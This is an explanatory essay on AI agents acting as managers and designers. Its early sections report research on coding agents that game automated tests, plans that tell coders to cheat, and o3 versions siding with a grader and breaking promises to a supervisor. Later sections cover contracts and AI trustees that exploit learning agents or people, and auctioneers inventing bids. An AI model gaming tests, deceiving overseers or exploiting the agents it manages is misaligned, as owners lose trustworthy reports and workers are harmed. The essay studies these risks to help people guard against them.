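A manager's score can also go wrong because of what its workers have learned. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that cheat on automated tests. They trained four small open models on synthetic documents about the testing software, including descriptions of ways to cheat it. They then rewarded the models for passing tests on difficult programming problems. All four learned to submit code that made the testing software report a pass without solving the problem. A stricter test, which the models never trained on, exposed the cheats.

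Hu and colleagues used two of these models as "source" agents and put them in teams with "clean" models, which had not had this training. In one experiment, an orchestrator assigned each new problem to one of four coders: a source agent and three stronger clean models. The researchers told it to get as many problems solved correctly as possible at a reasonable cost. It could see each coder's price, earlier submissions and record on the ordinary test, which counted cheats as passes. For comparison, the researchers replaced the source agent with a clean version of the same model at the same price.

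Several of the orchestrators chose the cheating coder more often than the one that didn't cheat. The preference also appeared in a version without prices, where the only goal was to solve as many problems as possible.

The prices in the main experiment can make such a choice look sensible. The source agent, which cheats, cost 2 per problem, and the most expensive clean coder cost 8. Suppose, with made-up percentages, that the source agent passes the tests on 90% of problems but solves only 10%, while the clean coder honestly solves 80%. The source agent then costs about 2.2 per pass, and the clean coder costs 10. Per problem solved, the source agent costs 20 and the clean coder still costs 10.

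These orchestrators only picked coders and wrote no code, so they had no chance to cheat directly. They followed written instructions to get problems solved correctly and had not been trained to maximise passes. The records they saw included the cheating code. A manager trained on the number of passes would have a stronger reason to favour the cheating coder, since each false pass would raise its own reward. It would not need a favour from the coder in return, though a manager that knowingly shields its workers might.

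### Plans that tell others to cheat

In another experiment, the source agents acted more directly as managers, writing plain-language plans that clean coders carried out. The source agents had trained only as coders, but their cheating extended to planning. One, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, told the coder to cheat in about 72% of its plans, nearly always openly. The other, based on Gemma 3 12B, did so in 31% of its plans and disguised almost a third of those instructions as legitimate steps.

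Hu and colleagues tested 13 coders on 163 problems. The table shows how often some of these coders submitted at least one confirmed cheat when they worked from the Qwen source's plans. In the second and third columns, a coder whose code failed the tests could try again, up to 16 attempts in all.

| Coder | One attempt | Up to 16 attempts, same plan | Up to 16 attempts, revised plans |
|---|---|---|---|
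| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.0% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.0% | 21.5% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 12.9% | 13.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.9% | 2.0% |

With a clean planner, none of the 13 coders had a cheating rate above 1%, so the plans caused most of the cheating. But coders submitted far fewer cheats than the plans called for. The Gemma source had less influence, and the highest cheating rate it produced in any coder was 6.1%. More attempts give a coder more chances to cheat, so part of the rise from the first column to the others would occur even if the coder were no more likely to cheat on each attempt.

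The difference between Llama and Claude Opus 5 matters for anyone building a team, because a manager's bad instructions do less damage when the workers refuse to carry them out. In the call-centre example, the worker had no qualms about neglecting y, and no reason to think it was wrong.

Managers also combine other agents' work. Hu and colleagues asked clean models to write one final program from four candidates. When an honest candidate had passed the test, fewer than 1% of the final programs were confirmed cheats. When only the source agent's cheat had passed, Gemini 3.1 Pro delivered a cheat in 34.5% of cases with the Qwen source, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 42.7% of cases with the Gemma source. Several other models never did. A pass record is therefore most misleading on the hardest problems, where an owner has the fewest honest solutions for comparison.

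### What code review can and cannot stop

Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of review. In the first, they asked each coder to check whether its own program really solved the problem before submitting it. This reduced cheating for every coder, but most still cheated sometimes.

In the second, a separate model accepted or rejected each program. These reviewers blocked most cheats, but most reviewers let more through when the researchers also told them that the program had passed all its tests, the same false pass that had misled the orchestrators. When the team received the reviewers' objections and tried again, every reviewer reduced the number of cheats delivered, some to zero or nearly zero. But these strict reviewers also rejected some correct programs.

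Rejecting good work is costly in itself, and it can also help cheating to spread. Hu and colleagues studied chains of coders in which each coder sees a few programs that passed the test for the previous one. Suppose that a small share s of those programs are cheats. The share among the next coder's passing programs is then roughly R · s, where

R = k · θ / u.

Here k is the number of examples each coder sees, θ is the chance that it cheats after seeing one cheat among them, and u is the chance that it passes without a confirmed cheat when it has seen none. A small amount of cheating grows from one coder to the next if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. Skilled coders reduce R because their honest solutions crowd out the cheats, while difficult problems tend to raise it.

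Hu and colleagues estimated R at 3.4 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3) for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems when the example came with comments that excused the cheat. Without such comments, R was below 1. In their experiments, the excuses became more common and more persuasive along the chain, even though the source agent had left after the first step.

Adding a reviewer between the coders multiplies R by the share of cheats the reviewer accepts, divided by the share of other passing programs it accepts. If it accepts 20% of cheats and 80% of the other programs, R falls from 3.4 to 0.85 and cheating dies out. If it still accepts 20% of cheats but only 50% of the other programs, R is 1.36 and cheating still spreads. This calculation assumes that the review doesn't change how the coders behave, and it applies only early on, while cheats are rare.

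The researchers made cheating more likely than in an ordinary team by giving the source agents documents about the testing software before training them to pass tests. Source agents that had only the documents or only the training hardly influenced other agents. But developers can't be sure their models have never read such material, because real programming manuals explain how testing software works. The models' written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning of cheating either. In nearly all of the Gemma source's cheating submissions, its reasoning never mentioned the cheat.

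### Does training make a model side with its grader?

A manager that creates useless sub-agents may have learned a habit that was once rewarded, or it may have learned a more general tendency to work out what its grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the general tendency reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking. A model can hack a reward out of habit without having a concept of a grader, and a reward-seeker can behave impeccably as long as it believes that its grader rewards good behaviour.

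Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that serves its developer and one that serves its grader act alike whenever the developer and grader agree. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues, most of them at the safety organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and the company's leadership preferred the opposite style. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If the first copy used its grader's preferred style in 70% of its programs and the second copy used that same style in 30%, the gap of 40 percentage points would measure how far the model followed its grader's preference over the leadership's.

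Documents saying only that the grader liked a style would not have been enough, because a model might assume that users liked it too and adopt it to please them. The researchers preferred training to a note in the prompt because a model may recognise a note as a test.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional European law. Gaps between pairs of parties that did not include the grader changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the others.

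The model's honesty also came to depend on what the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
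|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was less honest than the other version in the first column and more honest in the second. A company that tested the late version only with a grader that rewards honesty would get an excellent result but learn little about how the model would behave under a different grader.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the longer paper on the same experiments, also includes Kimi K2.5. On one coding style, the standard model sided with the grader by an average of only 2 percentage points, compared with 15 for a version that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to hack its rewards. The same kind of training raised the figure for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 33 to 86. The standard Kimi model's low figure is mildly reassuring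 about its training, but it comes from short programming exercises, not from managing sub-agents, and Højmark and colleagues stress that a model can seek reward in one setting and not in another.

A reward-seeking manager is worse for an owner than one with a bad habit, because inspections may not reveal the problem. Suppose the call-centre owner can measure y during an occasional audit, and scores the manager on √x + √y in those weeks. A manager that knows when the audits take place can pay 0.5 per unit for both tasks in audit weeks. If the worker again splits her effort evenly, x = y = 0.75 and the owner sees a value of 1.73. In every other week the manager pays only for x, and the value is 1.22. Nobody has yet run this test on an AI manager. Højmark and colleagues tested models that did the work themselves, and the call-centre example only shows how the same tendency could appear in a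 model that manages a worker.

### Assigning work instead of paying for it

None of the managers in these experiments paid their workers, and the workers' training did not continue while they worked for the manager. Kimi's orchestrator handed out subtasks, and the managers Hu and colleagues tested chose coders, wrote plans or combined programs. The rates therefore can't predict how often an AI that sets bonuses would misuse that power.

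A manager that relies on a faulty pass record still gives more work to whoever is best at producing passes, just as the call-centre manager buys more x. Wages could strengthen this effect. Hu's coders gained nothing from being chosen by an orchestrator, but a coder paid for each task would have a reason to cheat to be chosen, and one that kept learning could get better at cheating.

Lessons from human management may not transfer easily to AI agents. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses ideas from the study of organisations to build better teams of AI agents, but cautions that agents don't have the same incentives and motivations as people. It also notes that agents built on similar models tend to make the same mistakes, which is a reason to choose a reviewer from a different model family than the coder, in addition to any independent checks the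 owner has.

Another difference they mention helps the owner, because an agent can be stopped, returned to an earlier state and run again. The owner of the call centre can't replay last week with a different bonus, but an owner who suspects that half of an orchestrator's sub-agents are useless can repeat the job without them and see whether the answer gets worse.

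## Can a designer profit by exploiting agents that learn from its payments?

The workers in the previous section's experiments had stopped learning before a manager used them. If a worker keeps learning from its pay, there is another way to raise the designer's own score, because the worker's behavior today depends partly on what the designer paid it long ago.

### What "no regret" means

The no-regret learners mentioned earlier do about as well over time as their best single action would have done. A learner's regret per round, after n rounds, is

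(total payoff of the best single action − learner's total payoff) / n.

The learner has no regret if this number shrinks to zero or below, whatever payoffs it meets. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains why always choosing the action with the highest total payoff so far fails this test. An opponent can predict the choice and set that action's payoff to zero, so the learner has to randomise. A common method, exponential weights, might double an action's weight each time its payoff is 1 and choose actions in proportion to their weights. If action A has had a payoff of 1 three times and action B once, their weights are 8 and 2, and the learner picks A 80% of the time. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, a well-tuned version has an expected regret of at most 0.17 per round after 100 rounds and 0.017 after 10,000.

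Exponential weights is a "mean-based" method, which means it rarely picks an action whose total so far is well behind the best. That total counts old payments as much as new ones. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) shows how a designer can take advantage of this.

### With one kind of work, the trick gains nothing

Suppose a worker can do nothing or do a job that costs her $4 in effort and earns the designer $10. The best fixed contract pays her just over $4 for the job, so the designer keeps about $6 a round.

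Now suppose the designer pays $8 a round for 50 rounds and then stops. By then, working has earned her a total of $200 after effort. Each unpaid round reduces that total by $4, so she keeps working for another 50 rounds, until the total falls to zero, the same as for doing nothing. The designer has paid $400 for 100 rounds of work, an average of $4 a round, the same as before.

Other numbers give the same result. If the designer pays w per round for m rounds and each round of work costs the agent c, the agent works until round t, when m·w − t·c = 0. Average pay per round worked is then m·w/t = c. Higher pay buys more unpaid rounds, but the extra pay cancels the savings. Guruganesh and colleagues show that no changing contract beats the best fixed one when a no-regret agent has at most two actions.

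### Why moderate effort changes the result

Their main example adds a third action. With the amounts scaled up so that a success is worth $12 to the designer, the worker's choices are:

| Effort | Cost to the worker | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0 |
| Moderate | $2 | 1/2 |
| Full | $6 | 1 |

The designer sees only successes, so it pays only for those. Moderate effort becomes worthwhile for the agent at $4 per success, and full effort becomes better than moderate at $8. Either contract leaves the designer an average of $4 a round.

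Suppose the designer pays slightly over $8 for 50 rounds and then nothing. At first the worker makes full effort and gains about $2 a round. When the pay stops, the total for full effort falls by $6 a round, while the total for moderate effort falls by only $2. She switches to moderate effort for the remaining 50 rounds, and the designer gets half a success per round for free.

| Contract over 100 rounds | Designer's profit | Worker's pay | Cost of her effort | Worker's net gain |
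|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 per success | $400 | $200 | $200 | $0 |
| $8 per success | $400 | $800 | $600 | $200 |
| $8 for 50 rounds, then nothing | $500 | $400 | $400 | $0 |

When there was only one kind of work, a fixed contract already left the worker nothing beyond her costs, so the designer had nothing more to take. Here, a fixed contract for full effort must leave her $2 a round, because she could earn that much from moderate effort. The designer gets this money back once she shifts to moderate effort without pay.

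An auditor who saw only the pay records, and not her effort, would miss the problem. She received twice as much as under the $4 contract, so the designer might seem generous. Her learning rule also met its own standard of leaving her with no regret, because she would still have netted zero by making moderate effort in every round or by doing nothing.

Guruganesh and colleagues prove that when a designer pays a share of the proceeds, the best it can do against a mean-based learner is a free-fall contract, which pays a fixed share for a calculated number of rounds and then nothing. In some settings, the designer does best by paying that share in every round. Lowering the pay gradually is no better, because the designer can get at least as much by keeping the original pay for longer and then cutting it to zero. Free-fall contracts aren't always best when the designer sets separate payments for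 different outcomes. In one such example, a more complicated sequence earned the designer at least 0.764 per round, while the best free-fall contract earned at most 0.753.

### When the worker gains too

A free-fall contract can also leave the worker better off than the best fixed contract. Suppose she has three levels of effort besides doing nothing:

| Effort | Value produced | Cost to the worker | Share needed | Designer keeps |
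|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | $10 | $1 | 10% | $9 |
| Medium | $20 | $7 | 60% | $8 |
| Heavy | $40 | $23 | 80% | $8 |

A designer limited to a fixed share offers 10% and makes $900 over 100 rounds, while the worker gains nothing. With a free-fall contract, the designer does best by paying 80% for 75 rounds and nothing for the last 25. The worker puts in heavy effort while she is paid and gains $9 a round, or $675. She then puts in medium effort during the unpaid rounds and loses $175, which leaves her with $500. The designer ends up with $1,100. Stopping payment earlier would add rounds of light effort, which bring in only $10 each, less than the $11 a round the designer already averages.

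The gains can be much larger. Guruganesh and colleagues construct cases with n actions in which the combined gain grows in proportion to n and the agent's gain grows in proportion to log n. These results still hold when the numbers in the cases change slightly.

The worker's final total is what she would have earned if the designer had offered the average share throughout. In this example the average is 60%, well above the 10% in the best fixed contract. She loses when the average is lower than what she would otherwise have been offered. In the $12 example the average is $4 per success, so if the designer would otherwise have paid a steady $8, the trick costs her $200. Mean-based buyers in auctions can fare worse than the worker, because a seller can extract the entire value of the goods from them.

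### The designer has to know when the game ends

If the worker in the $12 example stays for 1,000 rounds instead of 100, the designer can keep her at moderate effort after round 100 by paying $4 per success. But it is still only $100 ahead of a fixed contract, so its lead shrinks from 25% to 2.5%. If it had known how long she would stay, it could have kept its 25% lead by paying $8 for 500 rounds.

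Guruganesh and colleagues prove that a designer can't keep any given percentage lead at every possible end date if the range of dates is wide enough, even by randomising. In the $12 example, their formula rules out a 10% lead once the latest possible end date is about 150 times as far away as the earliest. The designer can still gain something when the end date is less uncertain. The worker doesn't need to know the end date to achieve no regret.

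### Learning rules that resist exploitation

The worker in the $12 example has no regret about any single action, but she would have saved $100 by doing nothing in every round in which she chose moderate effort, because all those rounds were unpaid. This $100 is her swap regret, the most she could have gained by consistently replacing each action with some other one. A learner whose swap regret per round shrinks to zero can't keep working unpaid for half the game.

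Hartline describes a standard way to convert any no-regret method into one with no swap regret. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, show how much protection this gives. U* is the most a designer could earn per round by committing to its best rules against an agent that responds perfectly. A designer that makes no commitment can earn at most U* plus an amount proportional to S/T per round against a learner with total swap regret S over T rounds. It can sometimes earn significantly more than U* against mean-based learners.

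Many popular methods offer no such protection. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) lists exponential weights (also called Multiplicative Weights) among the methods that a strategic opponent can manipulate. In some games, though, protection leaves the learner worse off. If the worker with three levels of effort had no swap regret, the designer could do no better than its fixed 10% share, and the worker would get nothing instead of $500. To choose the better method, she would have to know beforehand which kind of game she was in.

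A group of learning agents is even harder to protect than a single one. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) consider sellers whose pricing software faces a marketplace owner with better data and unknown goals. Even if every seller's software has no swap regret, the owner may profit from changing its behaviour over time. When the sellers' software reacts to the same history, their prices can become correlated, for example by rising and falling on the same days, and the owner may be able to exploit a pattern that no fixed strategy would have produced.

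Collina and colleagues construct learning rules that protect the whole group without requiring knowledge of the owner's goals, provided every seller follows them. But the software has to compute an equilibrium among the sellers in every round. They also prove that no fast method can give both no regret and joint protection in every game, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. Complete protection may therefore be impractical with more than a few sellers.

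### Designers that start without knowing the payoffs

The free-fall calculation assumes that the designer knows the worker's costs. *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) studies a designer that knows neither the agent's payoffs nor its own reward function. In each round, the agent has a private type, such as being busy or idle, and reports it to the designer. The designer sees only this report and its own reward. The agent plans ahead, so it may lie now to distort what the designer learns and profit later.

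The method first makes such lies unprofitable by delaying the designer's response to what it learns. If the agent values each round at 90% of the one before, a benefit that arrives 50 rounds later is worth only about 0.5% as much to it as the same benefit now. The designer then estimates the agent's preferences with something like a binary search. It represents each type's payoffs as a direction in space, offers choices that divide the possible directions into sectors, and uses the agent's reports to narrow them down. Finally, the designer tries rules that might benefit it greatly, but leaves a safety margin in case it has misjudged the agent's incentives.

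Over T rounds, the designer's total shortfall from the best rules grows roughly like √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100 units over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 units per round. The reports help reduce this shortfall. In *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani and Bernasconi, 2026), the designer learns only from outcomes, and the agents' costs may vary in the worst possible way. The best achievable shortfall then grows like T^(2/3), or about 460 units over 10,000 rounds.

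Wu and colleagues' theorem shows that a designer can become very good at steering an agent using little more than its own reward signal. It doesn't show that the designer would learn to exploit anyone, because it compares the designer with one that uses the best rules for an agent that doesn't plan ahead.

### Would a trained designer find the trick by itself?

Guruganesh and colleagues derived the free-fall contract mathematically rather than training a designer to look for it. The closest experiment is in Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. In their ten-round trust game, a human investor receives 20 units per round and decides how many to send to an AI trustee. The experimenters triple the amount sent, and the trustee chooses how much to return.

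Researchers trained the trustee by reinforcement learning against a neural network that imitated human investors. They rewarded it only for what it kept and didn't tell it to build trust. Against 209 people, it made high repayments at first, cut them sharply later, and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it sometimes returned 75% to encourage them. The steering model described earlier learned a similar strategy without making payments, cooperating with its partner at first and then less and less.

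These results make it plausible that a reward-trained designer would discover something like a free-fall contract. The designer needs a known end date, which training often provides by running in episodes of fixed length, and the trustee in the experiment could see which round it was in. But the experiment doesn't test the theorem itself, because people are not mean-based learners and the trust game has no hidden effort.

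When Dezfouli and colleagues instead rewarded the trustee for keeping both players' earnings equal, it still built trust early but then repaid in proportion to what people invested.

*Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the game with language models as investors. The profit-seeking trustee earned 377 units from GPT-3.5, compared with 273 from people. It earned less than its partner when it faced GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 or Gemini 1.5. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 protected themselves by investing little, which also lowered their earnings with the fair trustee. All four models are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

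The same models were easier to steer in a simpler task, where they chose between two options 100 times. A trained AI had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each option but could choose when. To steer a model towards one option, it placed the other option's rewards at moments when the model was unlikely to pick that option. GPT-4 chose the favoured option 93% of the time, up from 57%, and GPT-3.5 chose it 68% of the time, up from 30%. People chose it 70% of the time in the original experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues.

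An auditor who counted the rewards on offer would have found the two options treated equally. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, proposes detecting such steering by modelling how a schedule of rewards changes a person's choices over time. The model has to fit the learner. In tests by Dezfouli and colleagues, the AI trained on human data got a standard learning algorithm to make the favoured choice only 55% of the time, compared with 73% for an AI trained on that algorithm.

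## Will the designer keep to the rules it announces?

A designer can use a free-fall contract to exploit a learner without breaking any promise. It can also gain by announcing one set of rules and following another. Most work on mechanism design assumes that whoever runs the mechanism follows its rules.

Suppose an auctioneer sells a painting by sealed bids under the second-price rule, so the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Ann bids 100 and Bob bids 60, so Ann should pay 60, but the auctioneer invents a bid of 99 and charges her that. Ann can't disprove it, because a rival might well have bid 99. Bob hears only that he lost, which is true. The two could expose the lie by comparing their bids, but bidders often don't know who else took part.

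The second-price rule is appealing because people can bid what the item is worth to them, since their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. But a truthful bid also shows a dishonest auctioneer the most that the winner can be made to pay. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) quotes a Connecticut auctioneer who charged a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was considerably lower. It also quotes a trade newsletter's report that online advertising auctioneers raised minimum prices after the bids were in.

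### The auction trilemma

Akbarpour and Li call a departure from the rules safe if everything each bidder sees could also have happened in an honest auction. An auction is credible if no safe departure raises the auctioneer's expected payoff. Their trilemma is that an auction with the highest possible expected revenue can't also be truthful, credible and static. Static means that each bidder acts only once, without learning what the others did. The result rests on four assumptions:

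- Bidders know their own values, which are independent draws from the same distribution.
- The distribution is "regular": v − (1 − F(v))/f(v) rises with v, where F(v) is the chance that a value is at most v and f(v) is the density at v. An even spread meets this condition.
- Only the winner pays.
- The auctioneer wants revenue, communicates with each bidder privately and makes only safe departures.

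An auctioneer can have any two of the three properties. The second-price auction is truthful and static, but not credible. To compare the other standard formats, suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 100. The seller's best reserve price, below which it refuses to sell, is then 50.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid. Ann, who values the painting at 100, does best to bid 62.50, which is also what she would pay on average in an honest second-price auction. The auctioneer can't charge her more than she bid, and selling to a lower bidder would bring in less, so it has no reason to cheat. But the auction isn't truthful, since Ann has to work out how far below her value to bid.

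In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. Ann and Bob can each safely stay in until the price reaches their value, so Bob quits at 60 and Ann pays 60. The auctioneer could pretend that a rival is still bidding, but it knows only that Ann's value is at least 60. If it pushed the price to 70, she would stay with a probability of 3/4, for an expected revenue of 52.50. Pushing it to 99 would bring in about 2.50 on average. An honest auctioneer gets 60 for certain. However, an ascending auction can take many rounds, and some advertising auctions have to finish within milliseconds.

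Without the reserve price, the auctioneer could gain by inventing bids up to 50 if Bob quit at 30. Ann would stay with a probability of 5/7, so the expected revenue would be about 36.

A different training reward can also undo these results. Akbarpour and Li note that little changes if the auctioneer cares about a mixture of revenue and social welfare. But a designer whose reward favoured Bob could cheat in a first-price auction. It could tell Ann that someone had outbid her and sell to Bob at his lower bid, without either of them noticing. An owner therefore needs to know what the designer is trying to maximise, as well as the mechanism's rules, to judge whether the mechanism is credible.

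### Sealing bids with cryptography

Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, avoid the trilemma by adding a second round and some cryptography. A cryptographic commitment works like a locked box. It hides a bid until the bidder opens it, and the bidder can't change what is inside. The auction has four steps:

1. Each bidder sends the auctioneer a commitment to a bid, along with a deposit.
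2. The auctioneer forwards all the commitments to all the bidders.
3. The bidders open their commitments, and the auctioneer passes the bids on so that everyone can check them.
4. The highest bidder wins under the second-price rule. Anyone who failed to open a commitment loses their deposit to the winner.

The auctioneer can still enter fake bids under false names. A fake bid of 90 that it always opens works like a secret reserve price of 90, which doesn't help on average because the announced reserve is already the best one. But it could gain by entering several fakes and choosing which to open after seeing the real bids. If it has entered fakes of 90 and 110, and Ann and Bob reveal 100 and 60, it can open the 90 and leave the 110 closed. Ann then pays 90 instead of 60. The deposit makes this unprofitable if it exceeds the auctioneer's gain of 30.

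The required size of the deposit depends on how common very high values are. Ferreira and Weinberg prove that a sufficient deposit exists when the distribution of values has a "monotone hazard rate", which rules out tails heavier than an exponential distribution's. For a class of distributions with somewhat heavier tails, a deposit can reduce the gain from cheating to almost nothing, but not always to zero. For some regular distributions, no deposit is enough, even with a single buyer.

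Part of the remaining weakness comes from private messages. The auctioneer could hide Ann's existence from Bob, ask Ann to open her bid, and then send Bob a fake commitment based on it. Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni (2023) prevent this in *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* by having everyone post messages on a public channel, such as a blockchain, where the auctioneer can't delete, delay or alter them. This makes the auction fully credible for the class with heavier tails, but not for all regular distributions.

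Selling several items gives the auctioneer new ways to cheat. With three identical items, it could announce four and make sure one of its fake bidders wins the extra one. *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (Ganesh and Zhang, 2025) shows that the same deposits keep the auction credible when the limits on who can win together form a "matroid", but not under any other kind of limit. Examples of matroids include a fixed number of identical items and a separate limit for each region.

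### Secret costs and secret deals

Even the first-price auction stops being credible if the seller has private information. In an example from *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025), two bidders each value an item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. Giving up the item costs the seller either 0 or 0.7, and only the seller knows which. In the most profitable first-price auction, the seller accepts bids of 1 or 5/3 if its cost is 0, but only bids of 2 if its cost is 0.7.

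Suppose the seller has no cost and the first bidder offers 5/3. The seller can pretend to the second bidder that its cost is 0.7 and ask for 2. Half the time the second bidder pays 2, and otherwise the seller accepts the first bid. The seller makes 1.83 on average instead of 1.67, and neither bidder sees anything wrong. Akbarpour and Li ruled this out by assuming that everyone knows the best reserve price. Banchio and colleagues prove that without that assumption, no static auction is both credible and optimal.

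Once bidders expect the trick, they bid less from the start, so the seller's freedom to cheat lowers its own profit. The ascending auction avoids the problem, and so does a first-price auction with a publicly announced reserve price, unless the seller makes a secret deal first.

Before the announcement, the seller with no cost could offer the first bidder a deal: "Bid 1.48, and I'll announce a minimum of 2. If the other bidder won't pay that, the item is yours." If the first bidder's value is 2, the deal raises their expected gain from at most 0.25 to 0.26, and the seller's expected revenue from 1.67 to 1.74. The second bidder loses the chance to buy at 5/3. Banchio and colleagues show that the optimal ascending auction withstands such deals, provided the seller approaches only one bidder, before any bids arrive.

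Revealing every bid and bidder afterwards, as the US and Canadian governments do in their auctions of radio spectrum, can make even a second-price auction credible if the auctioneer can't invent bidders. But losing bidders may want to keep their values private. Nakamura and Okamoto (2026), in *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility*, consider bidders with values of 100, 10 and 1:

- If the seller starts high and lowers the price, it never has to learn that the lowest value is 1. But it learns the highest value, 100, before it learns that the price should be 10, so it can charge the winner 100.
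- If the seller starts low and raises the price, it doesn't learn the winner's full value. But the lowest bidder accepts a price of 1 and refuses 2, which reveals their value.

A seller can run a second-price auction by asking bidders questions in private. Nakamura and Okamoto prove that with at least three bidders and three possible values, no such procedure can both hide how far losing values lie below the price and remove the seller's opportunity to cheat.

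### How much an operator can gain

AI agents may soon face these problems as buyers. Lovén, Gujar and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets*, extend the trilemma to markets where software agents buy services that share limited computing capacity. In their calculations, manipulating prices raised the operator's revenue by at most 0.02% of the total value the market created, and inventing bidders raised it by 0.9% to 2.2%. Neither reduced the total value, so judging a designer only on total value would not reveal that the operator was taking money from the agents.

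Besides public broadcast and commitments, Lovén and colleagues propose separating the operator from the revenue. An operator that earns nothing from higher prices has no reason to invent bids. But the separation has to be complete, because even a small ownership stake brings the incentive back. Separation also doesn't stop a supplier paid a share of the revenue from pushing prices up by understating its capacity.

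These results concern what an operator would gain by cheating. They don't show that an AI trained to maximize revenue would discover how to cheat, though in a second-price auction it would only have to report one false number.

### Changing the rules without lying

A designer can also fail to keep to its rules without deceiving anyone, by choosing what looks best at each moment. In the one-worker tax example, the revenue-maximising rate of one half took 25 of the 50 the worker earned. But once she has done the work, a higher rate can't make her work less, so the same designer would now maximise revenue by taking all 50. If she expects this, she doesn't work, and revenue is zero.

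The best rule to announce before people act is no longer the best rule to follow afterwards, a problem economists call time inconsistency. A designer that can bind itself collects 25, while an equally capable designer without that ability collects nothing. Good intentions don't necessarily solve the problem, because a designer that counts revenue in full and the worker's utility at half weight would also take everything once the work was done. The AI Economist's planner couldn't do this within a tax year because it had to set its rates at the start of the year.

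Online platforms often have more freedom. Sornwanee (2026), in *Very Credible Auction*, points out that a company may update its algorithm after users have supplied their data but before it allocates anything. In a first-price auction with two bidders, no reserve price and values spread evenly from 0 to 100, each bidder should bid half their value, so a winning bid of 40 reveals a value of 80. The platform can then offer the item for 80, and the winner gains nothing by accepting but has no reason to refuse.

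People who expect the designer to break its announced rules have no reason to reveal their values. Sornwanee proves that with a single buyer, the price ends up at 50 whatever the buyer reports. The platform can use the report in any way, but it learns nothing useful from it.

Fees that depend on bids raise the same difficulty. *Multi-item Non-truthful Auctions Achieve Good Revenue* (Daskalakis, Fishelson and colleagues, 2020) describes a bidder who stands to gain $1,400 from an auction and is then charged a $1,399 entry fee. The designer may have honestly calculated the fee from other people's bids, but the bidder can't check. Posting a fixed fee in advance removes this doubt.

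### The ratchet effect

Suppose a courier receives $100 a day for meeting a target, plus $5 for every parcel above it. She can deliver 20 parcels without strain and up to 10 more at an effort cost of $2 each. Each parcel is worth $8 to her employer. On the first day the target is 20. On the second day, an AI designer sets the target to the number she delivered on the first.

If she delivers 30 parcels on the first day, she earns $150, but the next day she has to deliver 30 to earn $100. If she delivers only 20 on the first day, the target stays at 20, and she can safely deliver 30 on the second day because the target won't change after that.

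| Over two days | Parcels | Courier's pay | Pay minus effort cost | Employer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target stays at 20 | 60 | $300 | $260 | $180 |
| Target updated, courier doesn't expect it | 60 | $250 | $210 | $230 |
| Target updated, courier expects it | 50 | $250 | $230 | $150 |

In the ratchet effect, agents hold back because good results lead to harder targets. The designer gains from updating the target only while the courier doesn't foresee it. An extra parcel on the first day earns her $3 after effort but costs her $5 on the second day, so she holds back if she has more than a 60% chance of still working there then.

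Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed the same trade-off for enterprises whose current output helped determine their future targets. An AI designer could create this trade-off without anyone deciding to break a promise. If its developers retrain it every night on the day's results, it may learn to raise targets because that worked on couriers who hadn't yet noticed the pattern. Once couriers noticed and began holding back, its data would become misleading, since such a courier looks just like one who can't deliver more.

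### Freezing the rules or letting them adapt

In the courier example, the employer makes $30 more by freezing the target than by updating it for a courier who expects the change. But a frozen rule can't be adjusted when circumstances change. If the value of a parcel fell from $8 to $4, the employer would lose $1 on every extra parcel it paid $5 for. Freezing a rule also preserves any mistakes in it. The call-centre bonus that made a worker neglect unsolved problems would do just as much harm if the manager promised never to change it.

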